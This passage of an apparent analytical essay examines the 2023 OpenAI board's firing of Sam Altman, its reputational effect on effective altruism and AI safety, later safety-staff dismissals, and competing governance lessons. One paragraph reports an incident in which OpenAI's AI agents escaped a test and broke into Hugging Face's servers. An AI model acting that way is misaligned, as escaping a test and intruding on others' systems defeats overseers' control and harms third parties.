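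The true value of s at OpenAI was probably much higher than either figure. The employees and Microsoft had seen almost none of the evidence about Altman's candour. They acted because of the danger to the company, which would have been much the same whether or not the directors were right about him.

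## Effects on the standing of people concerned with AI safety

Many people at universities, charities and other companies shared the directors' aim of keeping advanced AI safe, but nobody asked them whether firing Altman was a good idea. Within three days, commentators were linking the firing to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good by evidence and reasoning. Many of its members work on the risks of AI, and a foundation close to it, Open Philanthropy, was the largest funder of AI safety research. This association therefore affected many people who had nothing to do with OpenAI's board.

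### How one group's mistake spreads

*Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, a careers charity within the EA movement, discusses reputational harm to a field alongside the unilateralist's curse. People sometimes judge a whole field by one person's mistakes. The danger is greatest in new fields with no settled reputation, where success is hard to measure and opponents can use one mistake to discredit everyone. The guide suggests that AI policy may be the riskiest field it recommends.

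*A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole, 1993) explains why it can be reasonable to judge people by their group. When outsiders can see only part of a person's record, they use the group's past behaviour to guess the rest. In the model, an employer who doubts a worker's honesty gives the worker a less valuable task, so honest workers lose opportunities because of what others did. Newcomers who expect suspicion whatever they do have less reason to stay honest, and a single bout of corruption can become permanent.

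Donors and officials who knew little about a particular AI safety researcher could reasonably have trusted that person less after the firing. But there is no reason to think that this distrust made researchers behave worse, so the damage to their standing should fade as outsiders learn more about individuals.

The four directors had reasons to overlook the harm to other people concerned with AI safety. They would have to deal with trouble at OpenAI themselves, but any lost grants or cancelled meetings would affect people they didn't know. The harm also depended on the staff rejecting the firing, since few journalists would otherwise have examined the board's ideology. The directors expected the staff to accept the decision, so they had little reason to expect a backlash against anyone else.

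The directors could hardly have consulted the other effective altruists whose reputations would suffer. Discussing a plan to fire Altman with them would have breached the board's confidentiality and given some substance to the later charge of an EA plot. The directors also owed their duty to humanity, not to a movement, so it would have been wrong to keep Altman merely to protect EA's reputation. But if distrust of safety advocates made dangerous AI more likely, the directors should have included that harm in their estimate of the firing's effects.

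Overlooking a harm can do more damage than misjudging its size. Suppose the direct effects of a removal are worth 0.5, but it does harm worth 1.5 to other people's work, so that V* is −1. A director who considers both will wrongly favour removal 16% of the time, as in the earlier examples, but this rises to 69% if the director forgets the harm to others. If all four directors forget it, the chance that they all vote for removal rises from 0.06% to 23%, even if they judge everything else independently.

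### The reaction in November 2023

On Monday 20 November, while the staff were still signing their letter, Roberts (2023), in *OpenAI’s crackup is another black eye for effective altruism*, compared the firing with the collapse of FTX. FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been EA's most famous donor, and it had failed a year earlier in a huge fraud. Roberts admitted that it was hard to know how much EA had contributed to the trouble at OpenAI, but thought it a safe bet that the movement would become even less popular. He also quoted Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, who wrote that if this was "some EA, decel, AI safety coup", the board had destroyed $80 billion of value. ("Decel" is a term of abuse for people who want to slow down technology.)

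OpenAI's first venture investor, Vinod Khosla, was harsher. In Khosla Ventures' *OpenAI’s Board Set Back the Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, he called EA the directors' "religion" and wrote that its misapplication could have delayed free doctors for everyone. He also mocked Toner's job title at Georgetown. Khosla had money at stake, and he had taken a different view of OpenAI's unusual governance just before the firing, when he told a conference that people "get hung up on structure", according to Semafor's *The AI industry turns against its favorite philosophy* (2023).

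Some writers extended the criticism to people who had no connection with the decision. The Daily Beast's opinion piece *How AI Doomerism Caused OpenAI’s Sam Altman Firing Fiasco* concluded that the dispute was about ideology and that "a tiny group of doomsayers" had hijacked the company. It also attacked the Georgetown centre where Toner worked, the foundation that funded it, and their influence on AI policy. The directors had given almost no examples of Altman's lack of candour, so readers had little evidence with which to dispute the article.

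Orlowski (2023) wrote in *Sam Altman and the cult of effective altruism* on 26 November that EA had "emerged the loser" from the week. He thought OpenAI's board consisted of EA enthusiasts. That was wrong even about the four directors who fired Altman, and more so about the full board of six, which included Altman and Brockman.

A Semafor reporter made a more careful criticism, arguing that EA was detached from practical expertise and that the directors' poor execution showed it. She relied partly on an early report that the directors had not thought they needed lawyers, but it later emerged that lawyers had been involved in their discussions for weeks. Her criticism was partly right, because the directors did neglect other kinds of advice, but reporting errors like this one probably made them look more amateurish than they were.

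Some of the criticism came from within the movement. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had given millions to EA-linked organisations, told Semafor that the crisis showed the "fragility of voluntary EA-motivated governance schemes". He also cited a prediction market, in which people bet on future events, as indicating that the episode had been bad for AI risk, though such a market's price mostly reflects what its traders believe. Because Tallinn shared the directors' concern about AI, his disappointment is better evidence than Khosla's anger that the episode harmed their shared aim.

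Some reactions were less hostile. Platformer wrote that the board had "botched its role badly" but that somebody still had to balance OpenAI's mission against its need for money. An entrepreneur close to OpenAI told the Financial Times that the directors had been principled and brave, and doubted that "normal tech people" would take safety seriously in their place.

### The directors' ties to effective altruism

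Before the firing, OpenAI told a journalist that "none of our board members are effective altruists". Semafor dates the statement to September, but The Daily Beast places it in the week before its own article, which would mean mid-November. OpenAI added that the directors' contacts with the movement mostly concerned AI safety.

The statement was misleading about two of the four directors who voted against Altman. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, which also funded her centre at Georgetown. Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board* dates her arrival on the board to September 2021, shortly before Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, left it. Karnofsky had gained his seat when Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million. McCauley sat on the board of Effective Ventures, one of effective altruism's main organisations. The philosopher William MacAskill, perhaps the best-known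 effective altruist, had named her among the movement's "senior figures". She and Toner were also on the board of the Centre for the Governance of AI.

EA has no official membership, so OpenAI may have meant only that neither woman used the label. But the company could easily have described these ties, and its flat denial made the ties look secret when journalists wrote about them after the firing.

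The evidence linking the other two, D'Angelo and Sutskever, to effective altruism is thin. Semafor also attributed "deep ties" to D'Angelo, because he had worked at Facebook with Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, sat on the board of Moskovitz's software company, and voiced similar concerns about AI. Obsolete's *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?* disputes this. None of the long-standing effective altruists consulted for the article considered D'Angelo one of them, and his name had never appeared on the movement's main online forum, where Toner's had appeared 87 times and McCauley's 24. Sutskever's fear that AI could escape human control does not show that he belonged to the movement, since Alan Turing had the same fear long before it existed.

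The vote therefore depended on two directors, D'Angelo and Sutskever, who had weak ties to EA or none. Each had also co-founded a multibillion-dollar company, which makes it hard to blame the poor execution on the inexperience of effective altruists. Obsolete questions whether the other two directors could have passed that inexperience on to them. EA may still have influenced how Toner and McCauley weighed the risks, and their votes mattered because removal needed all four. But that is a much smaller role than many critics gave EA.

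### What surveys measured

No survey has tested how the firing affected opinion of EA or AI safety, but researchers were already measuring awareness of EA when it happened. *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA* reports a survey of American adults on 6 October 2023, six weeks before the firing. Researchers asked people whether they had heard of EA, then checked whether they knew what it was. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with close links to EA, surveyed about 5,600 adults in much the same way between February and April 2025 and weighted the results to match the adult population.

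| Date of survey | Said they had heard of EA | Seemed to know what it was | Passed a stricter test |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 16% | 3% | About 1% |
| February–April 2025 | 12% | 1–2% | About 1% |

The checks matter because many people claim to recognise terms they have never heard. In the 2025 survey, 8% said they had heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which the researchers had invented. In 2023, the pollster YouGov reported that 22% of Americans were familiar with EA and that 81% of those approved of it, but most of those who approved probably did not know what it was.

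Very few Americans knew what EA was either before or after the firing, so the great majority cannot have thought worse of EA because of the firing.

Opinions among people who had heard of effective altruism (EA) are harder to compare. In 2025, 65% to 70% of them felt positive about it and 20% to 28% felt negative, with no reliable change since summer 2024, but both surveys came after the firing. The one or two per cent of 5,600 people who had heard of EA also amount to only 56 to 112 respondents, which gives a margin of error of roughly nine to twelve percentage points either way. EA could have lost a good deal of support among informed people because of the firing without the loss showing up in these surveys.

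Rethink Priorities also described the movement, including its work on long-term risks such as AI, to people who had not heard of it. Of these, 57% reacted positively and 7% negatively. The positive share had fallen very slightly since the previous year, mostly because more people were neutral. The public therefore had no strong objection to the ideas, but these people were judging a short description rather than the board that had just fired Altman.

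A small number of people, including AI researchers, investors, officials and potential recruits, matter much more to AI safety than the general public does. Many of them followed the events at OpenAI closely. Earlier in 2023, a commenter on *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?* suspected that such groups might think much worse of EA than the public did, and asked whether anyone planned to survey them. A co-author of the post knew of no such plans. The best evidence of these groups' views after the firing is therefore what individuals wrote, which overrepresents angry people because they write more than indifferent ones.

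### Separating the firing from FTX

FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried about two weeks before OpenAI's directors fired Altman. Journalists were already writing about effective altruism (EA) as the movement behind the FTX fraud, and many of them covered the firing as EA's second scandal. Hostility to EA in late November 2023 could therefore have come from either event, or from the impression that the two were part of a pattern.

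There is much better evidence about the effects of FTX's collapse than about those of Altman's firing. In a December 2022 survey, effective altruists' satisfaction with the movement had fallen by between half a point and one point on a ten-point scale. Among the 951 people who rated their satisfaction before and after the collapse, 43% had become less satisfied and 4% more satisfied. Over 30% said they had substantially lost trust in the movement's leaders or public figures, according to *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?*. Outsiders noticed the collapse less. Only 13 of 233 students who had come across effective altruism mentioned FTX or its founder when interviewers asked what it was or how they had heard of it.

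In 2025, awareness of FTX was still associated with lower opinions of EA. Among people who passed Rethink Priorities' stricter test of awareness of EA, those who had also heard of FTX gave EA an average rating of 4.4, compared with 5.6 for those who had not. FTX may not have caused the difference, since people who follow financial scandals may be more sceptical of philanthropists anyway. The survey did not compare the opinions of people who had and had not heard of the firing. Awareness of OpenAI would be a poor substitute for awareness of the firing, because 62% of adults had heard of the company and most of them probably knew it for ChatGPT.

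Links to EA also appear to have been a liability at OpenAI before the firing. In an online discussion, *Sam Altman returning as OpenAI CEO in principle*, a commenter cited press reports that Sutskever had heard of a plan to remove directors with EA ties, partly to stop the press from portraying the company as "a bunch of effective altruists". This account is second-hand and relies on anonymous sources, but it fits Altman's attempt to remove Toner that October. If it is accurate, some of the damage attributed to the firing came before it and may have helped cause it.

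In April 2018, early employees of Bankman-Fried's trading firm, some of them effective altruists, tried to force him out because they thought he was dishonest and reckless. They lacked the power to do so and resigned together. They also warned the Centre for Effective Altruism, but Bankman-Fried remained a trustee of its American branch until 2019. Obsolete calls it ironic that critics blamed the movement first for failing to stop an executive its members distrusted, and then for trying to remove one. A general reluctance to act alone would not have answered both criticisms, because the complaint about FTX is that too few people acted.

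The firing probably made an existing reputation worse, mainly among people in the technology industry, but nobody has measured by how much.

### Safety staff at OpenAI after 2023

The clearest effect inside OpenAI was on who sat on its board. Rosie Campbell, who had worked at the company on preparing for AGI, testified for Musk's side in May 2026. The Mendocino Voice reported that she had worried that the new directors did not have "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones. Former directors Toner and McCauley had helped to run organisations concerned with AI policy, whereas of the new directors, Bret Taylor was a software executive and Lawrence Summers an economist. This change followed directly from the failed firing, so it is much easier to attribute than the later treatment of staff.

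Campbell also testified about the closing of two teams. According to the Mendocino Voice, she learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would dissolve her own team, AGI Readiness, and Superalignment, which worked on keeping very capable AI under human control. The date seems wrong for Superalignment, which broke up in May 2024 after its leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. OpenAI let members of the teams look for other jobs at the company, but Campbell saw none that would let her do the work she wanted, so she left. She thought OpenAI would find it "difficult to achieve the mission without that kind of work being done".

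The end of the Superalignment team is more closely connected to the events of November 2023. Sutskever had lost his board seat because of the firing, and the team lost one of its leaders when he left. Leike left for different reasons, writing on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its priorities. The failed firing did not cause that disagreement, but it may have weakened his position.

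The connection is weaker for AGI Readiness. Its head, Miles Brundage, left in October 2024, saying he wanted more independence and freedom to publish. Campbell said OpenAI had become more commercial over the years she worked there, which suggests a trend that competition and the cost of computing power would have encouraged under any board. When OpenAI's lawyer asked her about that cost, she agreed that developing commercial AI took a great deal of computing power but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission".

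In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three members of its safety staff. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of an incident in which its AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside organisation OpenAI had asked to examine the incident.

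OpenAI accused the three safety researchers it fired of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke company rules on sensitive information. Chan (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose the details.

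The three disputed this in a four-page letter and in separate posts. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak said OpenAI had told him, only verbally, that the problem was how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Wang said the company had accused her of accessing an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and she had asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it. Balesni believed the company had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The three also denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to The Information, and feared that the company would use their dismissal to justify limiting METR's access.

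Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without seeing the evidence. OpenAI may have good reasons for withholding details about former employees, and the three have an obvious interest in saying they were punished for caring about safety. Wang's account suggests that OpenAI gave different people different reasons, which could mean either that there were several real violations or that OpenAI was looking for pretexts.

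Neither side linked the dismissals to November 2023, almost three years earlier. Wang wrote that those dismissed "were not the first to be pushed out of OpenAI under suspicious circumstances", but this complaint about a pattern does not show that the failed firing caused it. The most plausible connection is that Toner and McCauley might have questioned the dismissals if they had still been directors, though either could have left the board by then for other reasons. The company removed people abruptly, cited a loss of trust and gave the remaining staff no specific evidence, much as the four directors had done when they fired Altman.

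### The directors' later reputations

Toner's standing recovered fastest. She kept her job at Georgetown and later became interim executive director of the centre whose name Khosla had mocked. In 2024 Time magazine named her one of the hundred most influential people in AI, and that September she testified before a US Senate subcommittee about overseeing AI companies. She has since argued for outside regulation of those companies. Officials were evidently still willing to listen to her, which suggests that the firing did not discredit everyone who had supported it.

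Sutskever received the most conspicuous praise. In October 2024, after winning a share of the Nobel Prize in Physics, Geoffrey Hinton, who had supervised Sutskever's doctorate, said he was particularly proud that one of his former students had fired Altman. He explained that Altman had turned out to care much less about safety than about profits, which was not the reason the directors gave. Sutskever had also helped to reverse the firing within five days. Hinton was already one of the best-known people warning about AI, so his remark is weak evidence of what less worried people thought.

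More surprisingly, neither Sutskever's part in the firing nor his open concern about safety prevented him from raising money from investors. He co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 and raised $1 billion for it within three months. The investors may have cared more about his record as a scientist than about his judgement as a director.

D'Angelo's standing suffered least, since he stayed on OpenAI's board and continued to run Quora. He had voted the same way as Toner and McCauley but had few ties to EA. He stayed partly because the directors insisted that the settlement keep one of them on the board, so his case is weak evidence that an association with EA caused most of the damage to the two women's standing. McCauley has said little in public outside her deposition, so it is hard to tell how her reputation has changed.

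The 2026 testimony weakened the charge of fanaticism against all four directors, because the incidents that witnesses described had little to do with ideology. It did much less for their reputation for competence, because it also showed how little they had checked. By then, people who were deciding in late 2023 whether to fund or join a safety project had long since made up their minds.

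## Competing readings of what the episode teaches

People who agree on nearly all the facts of November 2023 draw different lessons from them. Some blame the directors' judgement of Altman, and others blame the way they acted on it, their lack of real power, their inexperience or their timing. The five readings below are simplified arguments, and few supporters of any one reading would accept every premise as worded.

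### Overconfident action by a few

1. Four people made a decision that affected hundreds of employees and billions of dollars, largely on evidence from two executives.
2. They checked little of that evidence and asked nobody who was likely to disagree.
3. People in that position should trust their own judgement less than they are inclined to.
4. The directors should therefore have consulted more widely or held back.

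WilmerHale's lawyers criticised the directors for acting without a full inquiry or a hearing, but did not conclude that the board should have kept Altman. Murati testified that the process "wasn't transparent", as Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) reported from the trial. The Daily Beast was more hostile, blaming the directors' fear of AI doom, but the later testimony was mostly about Altman's honesty.

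The best evidence for this reading comes from Sutskever, who wrote the memo. He had criticised Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting the demands of Dario Amodei, who had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever concedes in the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* that he lacked "precise enough knowledge" of what those demands were. The memo also named a colleague, Peter Welinder, as a witness, but as far as Sutskever knew, no director had ever spoken to Welinder about it.

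However, wider consultation would have been biased in Altman's favor. The employees who knew him best depended on him for their jobs, and many held shares that his departure might make worthless. A chief executive who hires loyal people and controls what they hear will usually win a consultation, so a rule that boards must consult would most protect the executives who are hardest to supervise. The main charges also held up fairly well in sworn testimony, so the directors may have been careless but right.

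If this reading is right, a future board should ask at least one well-informed person with no stake in the outcome to try to refute its case for dismissal before the vote. If secrecy makes that impossible, the board should choose a step that is easier to reverse.

### The right decision, badly carried out

1. A board should dismiss a chief executive who repeatedly misleads it, especially about what its own members have said.
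2. Altman did this.
3. The directors were therefore right to dismiss him.
4. The dismissal failed because they prepared badly and explained almost nothing.

The best-known defender of this view is Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI. Mowshowitz thinks Altman's alleged lie to Sutskever about McCauley's opinion of Toner was enough on its own to require his removal. He argues that either the directors had a duty to fire Altman or they are "outright lying about what happened". But this overlooks the possibility that they honestly believed things that were untrue or that looked worse out of context. Mowshowitz also showed a news report on the firing to the chatbot Claude, which agreed that the firing was justified and poorly executed. As one of his readers pointed out, a chatbot would probably have agreed whether or not the report supported that conclusion.

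Mowshowitz thinks Altman "won because the opposition played badly", not through exceptional skill, since Altman had let three allies leave the board without replacing them. But Mowshowitz also thinks the directors' blunders get too much attention. The people who made them have lost their power, while Altman still runs the company, so his conduct matters more for the future.

Ann Skeet, who works on leadership ethics at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center, reached a similar verdict within ten days of the firing. In *OpenAI’s board might have been dysfunctional–but they made the right choice* (2023), she argued that nonprofit directors have cause to act if they believe the chief executive is not fulfilling the mission. She also criticised Altman for pursuing other companies while running OpenAI, and thought Toner should have resigned before publishing her paper. But Skeet acknowledged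 that nobody outside yet knew how Altman had misled the board, so her argument shows only that the directors could have been right.

The later testimony is stronger support, because Murati and Sutskever, two of the people who confirmed the main complaints, had helped to bring Altman back. According to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*, Sutskever told the court he had supported the firing but criticised his colleagues for rushing it and for the legal advice they had accepted.

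This reading's weak point is that it separates the decision from its execution. The directors could choose only among the firings that four busy people could carry out in secret, with no successor and little knowledge of the staff. If all of those were likely to fail, firing Altman that week was a mistake, even if he deserved it. Mowshowitz would reply that the directors had better options, and he is at least right that they could have written a fuller statement.

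A board that accepts his view has to do most of its work before the vote, by finding a successor who has agreed to defend the decision, gathering examples it can publish, and preparing a briefing for its main investor. Three days after the firing, Understanding AI's *Firing Sam Altman hasn't worked out for OpenAI's board* made the point briefly with a line adapted from television: "If you come at the king, you'd best not miss."

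### A paper power

1. A board can remove a chief executive for good only if the people the company cannot do without are willing to work for somebody else.
2. OpenAI could not do without its researchers or Microsoft's computing power, and both the researchers and Microsoft had a large financial stake in its commercial success.
3. They saw Altman's removal as a threat to that stake, and could ruin the company if he stayed away.
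4. No board could therefore have kept him out, however good its evidence.

Toner and McCauley (2024), two of the directors who lost their seats, came close to this conclusion in The Economist. They wrote in *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board* that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". They thought that if any company could have governed itself safely, it would have been OpenAI. Business Insider's *Former OpenAI board members say the company can't be trusted* (2024) quotes their view that Altman's return to the board and the loss of senior safety staff "bode ill" for the experiment in self-governance. Their argument excuses their own mistakes, since it implies that no board could have succeeded.

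Altman has said something similar, although he had no reason to excuse the directors. Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*, describes a 2024 podcast clip that Musk's lawyer played to the jury. In it, Altman said the board had "the legal ability to fire me" but "in practice it didn't quite work", which he called "its own kind of governance failure". When his own side questioned him, he pointed out that the old board had fired him, rehired him and appointed its successors. Both descriptions are accurate, because the directors used their formal powers but could not keep him out.

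Gwern, the essayist who explained the board's deadlock, thinks the directors were in a weak position from the start. Altman had co-founded the company, recruited its staff, negotiated with its investors and helped choose the directors. In Gwern's view, the directors had only the power Altman had given them, and they were slow to distrust him because he had given it freely.

#### Superstakeholders

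The most developed scholarly version is *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter published in the Harvard Law Review in 2025. Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use "amoral drift" to describe how companies with many small shareholders lose their social aims. Suppose a bidder offers a high price for a clean company, intending to make it more profitable by polluting. A shareholder with a thousandth of the votes can hardly affect the outcome, so they feel little responsibility for it and sell. Directors who want to keep control expect such bids, so they prioritize profit before anyone makes one.

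OpenAI's founders had protected the board from shareholders, but they paid employees and Microsoft partly with claims on future profits. The chapter calls such employees and companies "superstakeholders". They want profits as much as shareholders do and can also cripple the company by withdrawing their work or their computers. After the firing, some outside investors considered valuing OpenAI's shares at zero, which gave employees an obvious reason to want Altman back. The chapter concludes that AI companies may have "solved for the wrong variable". Its account of the directors' thinking is openly speculative. However, it suggests that the board misread the staff's power, which fits Sutskever's later testimony that he had not expected the staff to feel strongly.

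Microsoft's part in choosing the next board is the strongest single piece of evidence for this reading. Nadella acknowledged at the trial that he and his colleagues had discussed 14 people who might join the board if Altman returned. The Microsoft group vetoed at least two of them, and another later joined. Nadella called this input suggestions, but Microsoft had no vote on the nonprofit board, and outsiders without a vote rarely get to make such suggestions.

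However, the premises do not show that every board would have lost. OpenAI is a single case, and its directors had told the staff and Microsoft almost nothing. Nonprofit control has also lasted elsewhere. *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* (McDonnell and Rozenshtein, 2024) describes foundation-owned companies, which are common in Denmark. Most studies find that these companies perform about as well financially as ordinary ones, and the scarcer evidence on their social effects is also favourable. Few of them probably depended on one supplier and several hundred researchers as much as OpenAI did, so the comparison suggests only that a foundation can keep control of a company under easier conditions.

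#### What to do about a paper power

If the board's power was mainly formal, the remedies have to come long before any crisis. One proposal in the Harvard chapter is to give employees more shares if the company meets safety goals and fewer if it does not. But somebody has to measure safety, and a board that has drifted from the mission is a poor choice for that job. Performance periods also typically last three years, while some dangers may take decades to appear. Another proposal is for companies to pay staff in cash raised by issuing bonds, which a company need not repay if it meets its social goals. It would be difficult to find enough lenders who would accept such terms.

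Other scholars look to governments. McDonnell and Rozenshtein suggest that regulators could appoint one or a few directors of an AI company, but warn that unusual structures may give officials a false sense of security. ProMarket's *Who Will Enforce AI's Social Purpose* (2024) argues that protection from investors is not enough, because somebody also has to make sure that the board keeps to the mission. Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz, in *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, conclude that with so much money at stake, "some government authority" must remain alert. Their earlier article, *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (2024), complained that the press had concentrated on Altman instead of the charity. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, extends the argument to the teams inside AI companies that work for the public good. He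 expects them to achieve little unless they are independent.

### An inexperienced board

1. Boards of every kind mishandle dismissals when their members lack experience, sound procedures and a plan for the succession.
2. OpenAI's board lacked all three.
3. That is enough to explain the failure, whatever the directors believed about AI.
4. The lessons are therefore the ordinary ones of corporate governance.

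Lawyers and governance specialists tend to prefer this explanation. In the week of the firing, one of them told Fortune (2023) that people in Silicon Valley "don't tend to focus on governance" but that bad governance "can destroy a company". Trautman and Foster (2025), in *Sam Altman, OpenAI, and The Importance of Corporate Governance*, use the case to argue for professional, experienced directors. Their summary attributes the firing to the "three independent directors" and omits Sutskever, whose vote was needed for a majority. Nadella, in court, called the board's handling of the firing "amateur city".

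Sutskever gave the most direct support when he blamed the rush on the board's inexperience. He also blamed the legal advice, but the specialists consulted for *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say* (Atkins, 2026) thought poor governance was the more likely cause. According to the law firm Rimon (2026), one of those specialists, its lawyer Mark Franco, said that nonprofit boards have broad discretion over executives but should support decisions about them with proper checks, clear employment agreements and strong personnel policies.

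This reading also has some legal support. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) notes that Delaware, where OpenAI's charity is incorporated, applies largely the same corporate statute to nonprofits as to businesses. Its courts also measure nonprofit directors' duties by standards developed for for-profit companies. A judge would therefore have asked the usual questions about care and loyalty, even though the company was trying to build AGI.

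The most detailed list of lessons comes from two lawyers, Michael Peregrine and Robert Louthian, and the governance scholar Charles Elson. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Governance Lessons from the OpenAI Controversy* (2024), they stress that a chief executive acts as the board's delegate and that a serious lack of candour could justify dismissal. They think directors should reverse a decision if they find it rested on bad information, but that a board that does so mainly because of outside pressure will almost always lose its credibility. They also expected the staff's success to encourage employees elsewhere to defy unpopular boards, and compared it to "informal unionization without the actual union".

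The directors' records make it harder to blame inexperience for the lack of a succession plan. D'Angelo ran a company and sat on the board of another, and McCauley had spent five years on OpenAI's board.

The board's purpose was also unusual. Directors of a normal company would have treated its possible collapse as a decisive reason to compromise, but Toner could argue that even collapse might be consistent with the mission. Peregrine and his co-authors themselves call that an open question. A more conventional board would probably have handled the dismissal better, but might never have attempted it, because experienced directors know how much trouble a popular founder can cause.

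One lesson drawn from the episode is that a board should review its chief executive regularly, keep a written succession plan, and recruit some members who have dismissed an executive before.

### Too late rather than too soon

1. Some directors and executives had serious doubts about Altman for at least a year.
2. They raised most of those doubts in private, if at all, and set few firm requirements.
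3. Meanwhile the money at stake grew, and with it the resistance that any removal would meet.
4. They should therefore have acted earlier, more openly and in smaller steps.

No prominent commentator has made this the main lesson, but much of the sworn testimony points to it. Sutskever had considered removal since 2022, and Murati gave Altman her written complaints that September. McCauley described growing doubts about whether the nonprofit board was meaningfully overseeing the business, The Mendocino Voice reported. Employees heard none of this before November 2023.

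The directors may also have asked too little. Nathan Labenz, in *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, describes testing GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release and then contacting the board. He found that the board had not tried the model and did not know how easily users could get around its safeguards. Labenz saw only part of the board's work, and he does not think his warning led to the firing. Still, the directors could have asked for a demonstration without Altman's cooperation.

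Because Sutskever waited, the dismissal threatened much more money than it would have in 2022. Microsoft invested $10 billion in January 2023. The employee share sale that closed in February 2024 valued OpenAI at $80 billion, compared with $29 billion a year earlier, so the value of the staff's shares nearly tripled in about the time he waited.

The board may not have been able to remove Altman in 2022. Sutskever thought it was not feasible with the board as it then was, and the two executives did not bring their complaints to the directors until October 2023. But the directors had other powers. Zilis testified that the "entire board" was extremely concerned after the launch of ChatGPT. If that is roughly right, a majority at the end of 2022 would have supported a written rule that managers must tell the board before any major release. A later breach of that rule would have been a single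 fact that anyone could check, unlike a general complaint about candour.

Smaller steps would also have had risks. According to Toner, Altman tried to remove D'Angelo when D'Angelo began to supervise him more actively. A board that takes this reading seriously should therefore make its requirements formal while it still has a secure majority, record its objections in the minutes, and respond to the first clear breach.

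### Which readings fit together

Bad execution and inexperience are easy to combine as explanations because they account for the same blunders. They differ mainly in that someone who blames inexperience can leave open whether the decision was right. Some legal scholarship leaves that question open by accident. ProMarket gives safety concerns as the reason for the firing, and *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) also presents safety as the rationale people offered. Both predate the 2026 testimony, which makes Altman's candour central to the case.

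One can also believe both that the directors were overconfident and that Altman deserved to go. A board that reaches a correct conclusion on too little evidence has still taken a risk it should not repeat.

On a combined reading, the directors voiced their doubts too late and dismissed Altman too soon. These criticisms are compatible, since the directors could have spoken up a year earlier and still waited longer before dismissing anyone. Voicing a doubt lets others correct the doubter, whereas the sudden dismissal gave others no chance to do so.

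The main conflict is between the view that the directors handled the firing badly and the view that the board's power existed only on paper. Better preparation could have changed the outcome only if the board had real power, in which case the directors wasted it. Otherwise, preparation would only have made the defeat more dignified. A weaker version of the second view avoids this conflict, because the board's power may have been real in 2021 but shrunk as the shares gained value, so that by November 2023 the directors could have succeeded only by handling the firing extremely well. This version also fits well with the complaint that they waited too long.

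A future board can follow most of the advice at once, but the advice conflicts on secrecy. A board worried about its own overconfidence should consult more people before it acts, while one worried about bad execution may prefer to tell almost nobody until its plan is complete.

### If the directors had published their reasons

One way to compare the readings is to suppose that at noon on Friday 17 November the directors had published a two-page statement, but nothing else had changed. The statement describes the incidents they knew at first hand, includes the relevant messages, and leaves Murati out. Their evidence is as good or bad as it really was, there is still no permanent successor, the share sale is still pending, and Microsoft still has one minute's notice.

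| Reading | What should have happened next |
|---|---|
| Overconfident action by a few | Altman and others quickly find gaps in the evidence, and neutral experts think it too thin for a sudden dismissal |
| The right decision, badly carried out | Many employees refuse to sign the letter, and the dismissal stands |
| A paper power | The letter and Microsoft's offer come anyway, and Altman returns within days |
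| An inexperienced board | The first day goes better, but trouble follows over the successor and Microsoft |
| Too late rather than too soon | Employees ask why they are hearing about incidents from 2022 for the first time, and few change their minds |

We can't know whether a detailed statement from the board would have changed how people responded, but some of the testimony bears on the question. McCauley said that the directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman calling employees to say, "There's been an evil coup." If the reports were true, employees had a vivid account from one side and almost nothing from the other, and a detailed statement would at least have given them something to compare it with. Nadella testified that he "never got clarity" about the lack of candour, so his support for Altman doesn't show how he would have responded to a proper explanation.

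Murati's behaviour suggests otherwise. She had supplied much of the evidence against Altman, but she still worked for his return. By then, the company seemed close to collapse. Her choice shows that good reasons may not be enough to stop a revolt once it is under way, but it leaves open whether they could have prevented it.

The nature of the evidence would also have made it hard to publish. Toner testified that the directors called it "a pattern of behavior", according to Fortune (2026). A pattern can convince people who have watched it for years, but in a public statement, opponents can answer the weakest example first and treat the rest as equally weak. Toner published much of the case in May 2024, when she no longer had a vote and the employees had no decision to make, so the fact that Altman was still chief executive two years later is a poor test of what publishing it during the crisis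 would have done.

The earlier formula for the employees' choice gives a rough idea of how persuasive the statement would have had to be. By that formula, even an employee who agrees with the directors should want Altman back once the risk of collapse passes 1/(1 + D). Suppose that a share x of the staff accept the published reasons, that everyone else signs the letter, and that the risk of collapse equals the share who sign, 1 − x. The employees who agree with the directors will then hold out only if

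x ≥ D/(1 + D)

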